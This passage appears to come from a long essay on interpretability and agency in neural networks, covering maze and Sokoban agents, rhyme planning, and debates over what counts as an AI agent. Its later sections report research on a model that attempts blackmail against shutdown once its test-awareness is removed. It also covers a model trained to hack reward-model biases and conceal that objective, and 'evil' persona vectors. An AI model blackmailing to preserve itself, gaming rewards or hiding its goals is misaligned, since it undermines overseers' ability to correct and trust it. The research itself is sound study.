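Suppose that one unit is 1 when a sentence has a plural subject and −1 when it has a singular one, but nothing later in the network depends on it. A second unit is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would change the output. Copying either unit alone from a plural sentence into a singular one does nothing. But a search for a direction to copy along can find the diagonal between them. Copying along the diagonal adds 1 to both units, so the second unit goes from 0 to 1 and the output changes, as if the network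 had been using the first unit. Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". They argued that a successful edit needs further evidence to support it, but did not reject the technique.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the observed cases resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits. A simple adding network illustrates the first objection. One unit holds x + y, another holds z, and the output is their sum. If a swap raises the first unit by 5, the effect is the same as raising both units by 2.5, which adds 5 to the output, and then raising the first by another 2.5 while lowering the second by 2.5, which leaves the output unchanged. So even this swap moves the network partly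 along a direction that doesn't affect its output. If that were enough to make a result an illusion, no one could find x + y in this network, even though the first unit stores it.

The dispute has since narrowed. Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the original paper. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) ask whether the two directions that an edit joins are related when the network runs normally. They no longer ask whether the output ignores one of them. One direction separates the inputs into groups, and the other steers the output. If a map links two unrelated directions, the result is a "parasite feature".

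To show that false fits occur, researchers invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". They then searched for it in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Rotations had some effect but could not make the rule work consistently. A map that also stretched and slanted two of the rotated axes made it work, so that copying the subject's gender changed the verb's number. The researchers proved that such false fits exist for linear maps whenever the groups are far enough apart, and for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

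Unlike that rule, their second case is a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. The language model Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, and it might do so by recording whether to carry a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map reliably produced changes of this kind. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two directions that the map had found, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have done far worse. The paper acknowledges that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and this one may record the carry in some other form. Even so, the model did not need those two directions to get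 nearly all its sums right, although changing them could change its answers.

So both sides were partly right. An edit may use a direction that does not affect the output and still reveal a real variable, but high accuracy alone does not show that the network uses the variable in question. It is still unsettled how to tell, in general, whether two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues offer sufficient conditions, such as gender and number being independent in English, but no full definition.

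### Which limits on the map are more than choices

Supporters of the stipulation view can use all this. To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, someone has to decide which maps to allow, and the mathematics of causation doesn't settle that choice, just as it doesn't settle which variables to use. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept much of this. They define implementation relative to a class of maps and grant that even an unlimited map gives real control, since someone who has it can set the "partial sum" to 9 and get the output that the algorithm implies. Woodward's definition of a cause doesn't rule this out. They conclude that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but that saying so may explain very little.

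A follower of Dennett can answer that a map compresses nothing if it is as long as a list of the behaviour it describes. The adding network's map is a list that has 1,000 entries before it covers a single swap, which is already as many as a plain list of the network's answers. The rotation in the earlier example needs only one number, the angle. If we count the length of the map as part of the description, only the rotation compresses the behaviour.

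The describer chooses which maps to try, but the network's training also affects how complex a map must be to fit. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned the task. Maps with one or two layers came to fit perfectly only as training went on, and rotations came close only once training was complete.

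Simplicity can also justify attributing an algorithm that does not quite fit. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one pair of faces that it wrongly treats as the same. A more awkward algorithm with that exception built in would fit perfectly, but the simple one lets us say that the network made a mistake. Dennett treats the bars with a few wrong dots in a similar way.

A short map can still be misleading. The parasite features need only two directions. Geiger and colleagues give another example, a circuit for the task with two pairs. It checks whether the shapes match and separately works out the final answer from all four items in one step, without ever checking the faces on their own. But the faces match exactly when the shape check agrees with the final answer, so we can define "the faces match" that way in one line, and the circuit then fits the method of checking each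 pair and comparing the results. To intervene on this "variable", though, we would have to rewire the circuit, because no part of it holds the value.

Many researchers limit their maps to rotations or other linear maps because each layer of a network starts from weighted sums of activations, so it can easily use whatever lies along a straight direction. Linear maps have also worked for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and much else. There are exceptions, such as small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, which recorded each symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in their size. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored a causal variable non-linearly, but *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that such models use more complicated representations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the accuracy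 of rotations followed the model's real performance more closely than the accuracy of complex maps did. This inclined them to trust rotations more, though they admitted that they could not justify this formally. Linearity is therefore a good first guess about how networks store things, but it should not be part of the definition of "implements".

Success on new inputs has the best independent support, because it does not depend on what the describer prefers. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones, since complex maps did well on fresh examples of the same kind even in untrained models. The map for Juana and Kristi failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in its training. However, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task,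 such as giving prices in Turkish lira when the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers. Other methods could fail on these altered versions.

The same idea explains what is wrong with the circuit that never checks the faces. A child who checks each pair and someone who works out the answer from all four items at once would agree on every question about shapes and faces. If arrows replaced the faces, the child could learn to tell an up arrow from a down arrow and apply the same method. The other person would probably have to learn the new version from scratch.

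Someone still has to choose which new inputs matter, as with the mazes that contain a lemon, but tests on those inputs can then show that the goal description is wrong. An engineer who thinks she has found the maze network's goal can finalize her map using one set of mazes, write down where the marker should go after each swap in mazes of another kind, and then run them. She can also delete the directions she found and see whether the marker still reaches the cheese. She can then repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search finds a "goal" there too, the finding reflects her search method rather than anything the network learned.

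## Experiments that look for goals and plans inside trained networks

Researchers have run several of these tests on real networks, but seldom all of them on the same network. For each result, we should ask whether changing the supposed goal or plan changes behaviour as the attribution predicts, whether it still does so in situations unlike those where researchers found it, and whether a narrower description, such as a habit set off by a single cue, would predict the behaviour just as well. We should also ask whether the state is a plan or a goal, because a plan for getting one box round a corner is no longer needed once the box is there, whereas a standing goal should affect what the system does in many different tasks.

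### The cheese or the corner

Unlike the maze network in the earlier examples, the real one that Mini and colleagues analysed in 2023 does not always head for the cheese. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner earned the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and ignored it in others, often heading for the corner instead.

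The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance improved the predictions even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. This would be odd if the network's goal were simply to reach the cheese, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. It looks more as though cheese that is close by in the picture triggers the cheese-seeking.

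About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*. The researchers inspected them and found eleven with high values where the cheese is. They then ran the network in one maze while replacing the values in these eleven channels with those from another maze. The most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The edit may also have worked in some of the other 60 per cent, because the same turn may lead to both the old location and the new one. The 11 per cent is more of a problem, because it should be close to zero if the channels carried only the location of the cheese.

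In a simpler edit, the researchers set one activation in one of these channels to a large positive value. The network often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze, but it was much easier to steer to places near its usual path to the top right than to places far from it. To measure this, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to each square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every step had those probabilities, the network would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move about once in 78 attempts with the first edit and once in 38 with the second. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

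Other edits worked only when added or only when subtracted. The researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference while the network ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar pattern for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away.

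If the cheese pattern controlled how much the network wants cheese, adding it should have changed the network's behavior. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. In terms of beliefs and desires, then, most of these edits changed what the network believes about where the cheese is and left its desires unchanged. To change the goal, as in the imagined experiment with cheese and water, an edit would have to make the network register the cheese but go for something else. Adding the corner pattern comes closest to this.

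Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. "Head for the top right, but turn aside for cheese that is close" predicts its moves better than "it wants the cheese" does. The experiments show that the second description is a poor one for this network, although it would have looked perfect in the training mazes. A supporter of the stipulation view could say that we may call this two goals, one goal with a condition attached, or a pair of habits, and that we can't find out which is correct by editing the network, which seems right as a point about wording.

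### Plans in a box-pushing game

The maze experiments give little evidence about plans, because a network could find its way through a maze by choosing one good step after another. Sokoban, a puzzle game, is much harder to solve this way. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull a box back. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable.

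Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game through reward alone, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, keeping some of its activations from one move to the next.

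The researchers guessed that a network that plans would represent, for every square of the board, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square and the direction from which it will next step onto it, if it ever does either. They trained *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict these directions from the 32 activations for the square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets, covering squares that the agent would not reach for many moves. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and then a longer one that worked.

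All this shows that the activations predict what the network will do. To find out whether they affect it, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random patterns of similar size. There were 200 levels in which they redirected the agent itself and 200 in which they redirected a box, and these are the success rates:

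| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe's patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points between patterns. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The result for boxes in the first layer is therefore fairly weak, but in the third layer the difference from random patterns is large for both the agent and the boxes.

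A narrower description, that the network stores a direction for each square and the agent follows the one for the square it is on, is accurate but does not explain how the directions form a route that solves a level the network has never seen. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the explanation by examining the weights of another network of the same type. Some weights start a path at each box and each target. Others extend it one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. Where two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

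They also found that the network stores its plan more simply than the probes suggested. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold future moves, usually with a separate channel for each direction. Erasing what these 59 had carried over from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. The gap remained large when the number of channels was equal, since erasing a random 37 of the 59 cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

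Taufeeque and colleagues then tested how often they could make the agent take a different next move by editing the channels, and how often by making edits based on probes. For box movements, editing the channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time and the probe edits 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Channel edits often failed there partly because those channels have no influence while the agent is pushing a box. Probe edits did worse because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which help predict the network's moves but can't be used to change them.

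The attribution also holds outside the conditions in which the researchers made it. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. Bush and colleagues give examples of their own network forming plans in levels with extra boxes, with walls that appear and disappear, and even with the agent removed. These are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how often the attribution would fail.

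Each step in training reduced the network's reward by 0.1 points, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the channels do not record the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because a short path takes less time to join up, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. Saying that the network uses whichever route connects first is therefore narrower and more accurate than saying that it wants to save steps.

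They nevertheless say that the network settles whether *mesa-optimisers* exist, meaning trained systems that pursue their own goals through internal reasoning. They have good evidence for the reasoning but weaker evidence for a goal, because these edits changed the agent's route without changing its destination. If the network has a standing goal of getting boxes onto targets, that goal is probably in the weights that start a path at every target. A direct test would be to change those weights so that paths start at some other kind of square, and see whether the agent then pushes boxes there.

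A defender of stipulation could point out that the researchers had to decide what counts as a plan. Researchers had usually said that a system plans only if it consults an explicit model of its world, which this network doesn't do. Bush and colleagues chose a looser definition, which requires only that the system form possible courses of action, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on the result. The two studies also chose different variables to represent the plan. But one set gave better control than the other, a result the researchers could not stipulate.

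### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, which raises the question of whether they ever plan beyond the next one. Rhyming verse is a good test, because a writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the end of a line will often get stuck.

Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, found signs that it considers possible rhymes well before it needs them. That evidence was qualitative, so *What's the plan?* (2026) uses simpler methods that work on many models. It describes planning circuits in other models that resemble those in Haiku. Adding a pattern to a model's activations could change the rhyme it produced, such as one in "-ight", or its answer to a question, such as "whale".

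*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a long study of Claude models, provides a more detailed example. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a short introduction to it. The study's main tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds one direction in the model's activations for each token in its vocabulary. To find the direction for "light", the researchers calculate how small changes in the activations would change the model's tendency to say "light", now or later in the text, and average this over a thousand sample texts. They can then read the model's state by seeing which directions are strong, or edit it by swapping the strengths of two directions. For example, if the activations contain 3 units of "fight" and 1 of "light", the swap leaves 1 of "fight" and 3 of "light" and changes nothing else.

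The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a first line that ended in "night". Before the model had written any of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light".

The swap also changed the word before the last one, from "coming" to "morning", as we would expect if the model had settled on a rhyme and was working towards it. The last word is less interesting, because the researchers had defined the "light" direction by its tendency to make the model say "light", and they applied the swap throughout the text.

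A narrower explanation is that "morning" and "light" often occur together, so the direction for "light" may make the model more likely to produce "morning" whether or not it is planning a rhyme. Researchers could test this by making the same swap at the same point in a line of prose, where nothing has to rhyme, and checking whether "morning" still appears. They could also use rhymes that require a grammatical change earlier in the line, such as a plural verb, because word association is less likely to produce such a change.

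Even if the model did plan this rhyme, the plan lasts for only one line, so it is not evidence that the model has a standing goal of writing good verse. Similarly, a detour in Sokoban does not show what goals the network has in general.

### States that many processes use

The study's larger claim is that the directions found by the lens form a *global workspace*. The term comes from a theory in neuroscience that we become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers ask only whether some of a model's internal states are widely available in this way, and take no position on whether the models have experiences. Wide availability matters here because a goal, too, ought to influence many different processes.

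In one experiment, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tested 50 prompts of this kind, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

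The researchers also swapped the two answers directly, to check whether the animal swap worked only because the direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "6". Swapping the animals took effect in clearly earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

They also tested whether different processes use the same state, by swapping the concept "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to match China. But across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap gave the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the lens, and it worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may process small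 numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that the lens does not find.

A workspace of this kind guides some of a model's behaviour but not all of it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace. When asked to name the language, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected when a sentence in French interrupted the text. So "the model believes that the passage is in French" predicts some of its behaviour after the swap but not the rest.

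Someone who holds the stipulation view could object to the choice of directions. The lens looks for one direction per token, so it can find only states that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and they also ran a test that could have counted against their choice. They built representations of the unspoken intermediate step (the spider, for example) without using the lens, and split each into a part that the lens directions could describe and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped it from affecting the lens directions further on. Choosing directions by vocabulary did not guarantee that most of the influence would lie along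 them.

The spider and the language are things the model represents, not goals, but one experiment comes closer to involving a goal. The researchers showed the model a history of choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" when the prompt said "happy" and "switch" when it said "sad". Swapping these words reversed the model's choice in both cases. Because the prompt had named both strategies, this is evidence of a decision about one task, much like the rhyme.

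Another experiment concerned Sonnet 4.5's belief that it was being tested. In a fictional scenario, the model reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair also plans to shut the model down. The lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". Without any edit, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test in 71 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for about thirty words connected with tests and simulations. After that, the model mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180.

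This suggests that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. It is weaker evidence for a hidden goal of survival, because the researchers removed words about testing but did not change how much the model cared about being shut down. In most of the edited runs the model still refused to blackmail, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

The study's best evidence for something more lasting comes from training. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained it to behave differently in those cases. The lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those cases, and removing the new directions largely undid the improvement. Learning what to say in one setting therefore affected what the model did in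 another, through states that the researchers could identify and remove.

A model may still have a goal that the lens does not detect. The researchers do not claim that all strategic behaviour passes through the workspace, and they suggest that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without it. A standing goal that training had reinforced thousands of times might bypass the workspace in the same way.

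### An objective that researchers put there

Methods for finding a standing goal are easier to judge when we already know that a model has one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and published the trained model for others to study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

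The objective involves *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or write whole numbers with a decimal point. They then trained it to give answers that exploited these biases. Finally, they trained it not to reveal any of this.

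To test whether the model had acquired a goal or about fifty separate habits, the researchers kept five biases out of the second stage. Llama had read about these biases, but it had never been rewarded for exploiting them, and the researchers had removed every example in which they could have come up. The trained model exploited these five more often too. We could have predicted this from the description "it tries to please reward models", but not from a list of habits. A different training method, which had the model imitate high-scoring answers, generalised less well to the five biases, so the same examples do not always produce the same general disposition.

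This is the clearest case so far of behaviour that carries over to new tasks as a standing goal should. But the model might be behaving as it has read that AI systems behave, without trying to please anything. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling the model about a new bias and adding that other AI systems ignore it. The model should exploit the bias anyway if it seeks high scores, but not if it imitates AI systems.

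After the final stage of training, the model almost never disclosed its objective, even to an automated questioner that already had a description of it. It still exploited the biases about as often as before. Asking a system about its goals can therefore be a poor way to find them.

The researchers also used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into a large number of features, and examined the twenty features most active at the start of the model's answers. One of them became active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added a needless decimal point or recommended a film, and also on the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues take this to suggest that the different behaviours share a mechanism. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* similarly reports that the lens showed "reward" and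 "bias" in a model trained to score highly with biased reward models.

Neither observation shows that the state causes the behaviour. The feature may help make the model exploit the biases, or it may only accompany that behaviour. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so it is hardly specific to one goal. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that did not already know the objective.

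Supporters of the stipulation view can point out that the researchers knew which description to look for because they had written the documents, much as Al and Bo knew what the strings between their boxes meant. With a goal that nobody designed, someone would first have to guess that film recommendations and decimal points belong together. But an experiment could settle whether they do belong together in the model. If turning the feature down made the model stop recommending films, adding decimal points and exploiting the five biases it had never been rewarded for, while leaving its other behaviour mostly unchanged, it would be reasonable to call the feature part of a goal. If only one of these habits faded, "it wants to please reward models" would be a convenient summary of several causes.

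## Where the boundary of an AI agent falls

Suppose the experiment on Llama succeeded, and the feature turned out to be part of a goal of pleasing reward models. We would still need to say what has the goal, because Llama 3.3 70B is a file that people can download and run as many times as they like.

### Five candidates

A hypothetical company uses a language model to book travel for its staff. The assistant holds 200 conversations at once, looks up fares on a booking site, and rereads a file of notes before each reply. It keeps choosing the cheapest ticket, even for people who would prefer a convenient one. Something seems to have the goal of saving money, and that goal could belong to any of at least five things.

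| Candidate | What persists | What someone can copy or change separately | What its goals help to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The same numbers, until someone retrains the model | Anyone with the file can copy it, and retraining affects every later conversation | What the model tends to do for any customer |
| One instance | The text of one conversation and the activations computed from it | Anyone can copy the text and continue it in two ways, and a new instruction affects only this conversation | The next moves in this conversation |
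| The persona | A recognisable character, such as a helpful assistant | Prompts, training or edits to activations can shift it | Attitudes on many topics, while the character lasts |
| The model with its tools and notes | The notes and the access to the booking site, even if the company changes models | The company can edit the notes without touching the weights | What the assistant will do tomorrow, in a new conversation |
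| A group of instances | Shared messages and a division of labour | Members can join, leave or replace one another | What the members will achieve together |

Interventions can help us choose where to draw the boundary. If the thrift comes from training, editing the notes may not remove it, and the same model will probably be stingy for other companies too. If it comes from a line in the notes about the finance director's complaints, deleting that line will change all 200 conversations but not those at other companies. If it comes from one employee's request for the cheapest ticket, removing that request won't affect the other 199 conversations.

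However, a change that reaches many conversations does not by itself make them one agent. An advertisement can make a thousand people want the same shoes, but each of them can later lose interest while the others don't. Every conversation, by contrast, keeps depending on the notes. Thrift that comes from training is somewhere in between, because all 200 conversations start with it, but an employee may talk the assistant out of it in one of them. It therefore seems best to treat the weights as the source of a tendency that each conversation has separately, and the notes as part of a larger system that has the goal as a whole. One assistant may have several goals, some belonging to individual conversations and others to the larger system.

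### One conversation on many computers

Philosophers have mostly asked which of these candidates, if any, is a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the debate and reports that David Chalmers rejects the model itself for three reasons: it is an abstract object that may never run, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs and desires fits it. He also rejects the hardware, because a service may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while a single chip works on many people's conversations at once.

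In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that we talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He uses the prefix to leave open whether their beliefs and desires are real. If the service switches to another model halfway through, he counts one continuing *thread*, because the second model takes over the conversation from the first.

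Jonathan Birch thinks that no single partner is present throughout a conversation with an AI. Each step is processed separately, which he compares to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Even if each doctor reads a full transcript of the earlier appointments, the patient has not had the same doctor all along. Birch calls the impression of a single partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

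Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than a transcript connects the steps. When a language model processes a token, it stores lists of numbers that it can look up while processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. Some stored numbers hold something like a plan. Given a line of verse that ended in "grab it", a Claude model activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began the next line, and the stored numbers kept that feature available until the model wrote the word.

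The size of this store proves less than it seems to, because the model computed all of its roughly 8 million numbers from 100 tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each token, and 1,700 bits are enough for all 100. Anyone with the weights and those 1,700 bits can compute the stored numbers. When services move a conversation to another server, they usually have the same model read the transcript again, which reproduces the numbers almost perfectly. So Birch is right that the text and the weights contain everything that carries over. But his comparison with doctors fails, because two doctors can form different opinions from the same notes, while two servers with the same weights will arrive at the same plan from the same transcript.

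Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether the stored numbers affect a model's behaviour. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the numbers stored for the model's earlier replies by about 15 per cent along one direction, in 16 of its layers. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original numbers and a language model every time with the shifted ones. On twelve other questions, the average score for how far the model kept up the conscious character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9. They describe the results as preliminary, but this is the right kind of evidence for treating one conversation as a causal unit, because changing its past states changed what it did next.

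Unlike Chalmers, Beckmann and Butlin count two minds when the service switches models, because the new model cannot use the old one's stored numbers and has to compute its own from the text. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might work toward "habit" instead of "rabbit". Someone who only wants to predict the conversation can use either count, depending on the prediction. The topic and any written instructions will survive the switch, but a plan that the first model never wrote down may not.

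### The character and whatever plays it

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and others proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. They give the example of twenty questions, where a person who says she has thought of an object normally has one in mind, but a language model may not. If we ask the model to reveal the object, then regenerate its answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. On this view, a chatbot that says it is afraid of being shut down is playing a character who is afraid.

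Even so, the character's goals can still affect what happens. A model that plays a thief and has access to a bank account would still move the money. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a "zoo" of positions on which language models only play roles, and they discuss what evidence would separate role play from genuine agency. In one of their examples, a model describes its own stage fright. The model's words resemble a nervous person's, but this doesn't settle whether it is only playing a role, because someone who really was nervous would also use such words. We would want to know whether the state behind the description has other effects, such as making the model avoid tasks with an audience.

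Since 2025, researchers have found that some characters have an identifiable basis in a model's activations. Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to express hostility to humans and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Other researchers then found directions in models' activations, called *persona vectors*, that help explain such changes. They can produce the bad behaviour by adding activation along an "evil" direction, and suppress it by subtracting that activation. As Beckmann and Butlin point out, a model is unlikely to learn political opinions from insecure code. The training more probably switched on a character the model could already play.

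*The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers a much wider range of characters. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, including a librarian, a ghost and a demon, and averaged each model's activations for each role. Beckmann and Butlin report that four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, while Qwen 3 32B needed eight and Llama 3.3 70B needed nineteen. In all three models, the most important direction ran from roles like the usual helpful assistant to fantastical ones.

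Pushing a model along this direction can change what it says it is. In one exchange from *The Assistant Axis*, someone asked Llama, which was playing an engineer, whether it was a large language model. It said it was, but that it was also an engineer. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it denied being a language model.

A persona can therefore cause behaviour on many topics, and some of a model's other states depend on it. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. For the usual assistant, this direction is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but under the evil persona it becomes strong for phishing.

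It is harder to say whether a persona also *has* goals. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously two views on which it does. On one, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active, so a conversation that moves from the helpful assistant to the self-described conscious being contains two minds in succession. On the other, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a given persona, in whichever conversations it appears. On this view, someone who loses their account and coaxes the same character out of the same model has found the same individual again.

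The first view has trouble with memory, because the new persona can draw on everything the model stored under the old one. People make the same point about Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his skull. He kept his memories, and we normally count him as one person throughout. The second view has the opposite problem, because the same persona may believe one thing in one conversation and the reverse in another, with no information passing between the two.

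The second view also requires personas to have boundaries, so that we can tell when the same one has returned. Some evidence suggests they do. Training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous sports pushed models in very similar directions, and other researchers found it difficult to bring a model back once a conversation had made it "evil". But Qwen moved towards the conscious character gradually over the conversation, which seems to count against a sharp boundary. Researchers could test for boundaries by starting many conversations at points between personas, continuing them with neutral questions, and checking whether the model always settles into one of a few personas.

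Even if they did, it might be better to treat a persona as a state of an instance than as a separate agent. The experiments show that changing the persona changes what an instance does, but changing a person's mood also changes what they do, and we don't treat the mood as a separate person. In another of Beckmann and Butlin's experiments, the persona seemed to be active only while the model was writing. While the model read the user's messages, its position between assistant and non-assistant was nearly the same whichever persona it used in its replies. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this view of personas as personalities is coherent, but don't think we have to adopt it.

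### Borders that a system sets for itself

So far, we have drawn these boundaries ourselves to help us predict or change behaviour. Some theorists think certain systems have their own boundary, which would exist whether or not it helped anyone.

*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, is used to identify sets of elements that constrain one another so thoroughly that any division of the set loses information. Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position. If we know both positions now, we know both next positions, which is 2 bits. If we cut the connection from A to B, so that B's next position is random, we know only 1 bit. If instead A sets B but B has no effect on A, there is no connection from B to A to cut. Dividing the pair in that direction loses nothing, so the pair does not count as one unit.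 The theory's measure, Φ, is more complicated, but it also depends on the cut that loses the least information. A border falls around a set if adding or removing any element would lower Φ.

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a simulated creature that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others, with 97.7 per cent success. The creature has two sensors, two motors and three inner elements that all affect one another. Influence runs only one way from the sensors to the inner elements, and only one way from the inner elements to the motors, so adding a sensor or a motor to the inner elements reduces Φ to zero. The border therefore falls around the three inner elements, and the creature's own sensors and motors are technically part of its environment.

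The three inner elements consist of 43 simpler logic gates, and Φ was higher for the three elements than for the 43 gates. So the theory also ranks one level of description above the other, though Albantakis and colleagues could not check every possible grouping and accept that another might have a higher Φ.

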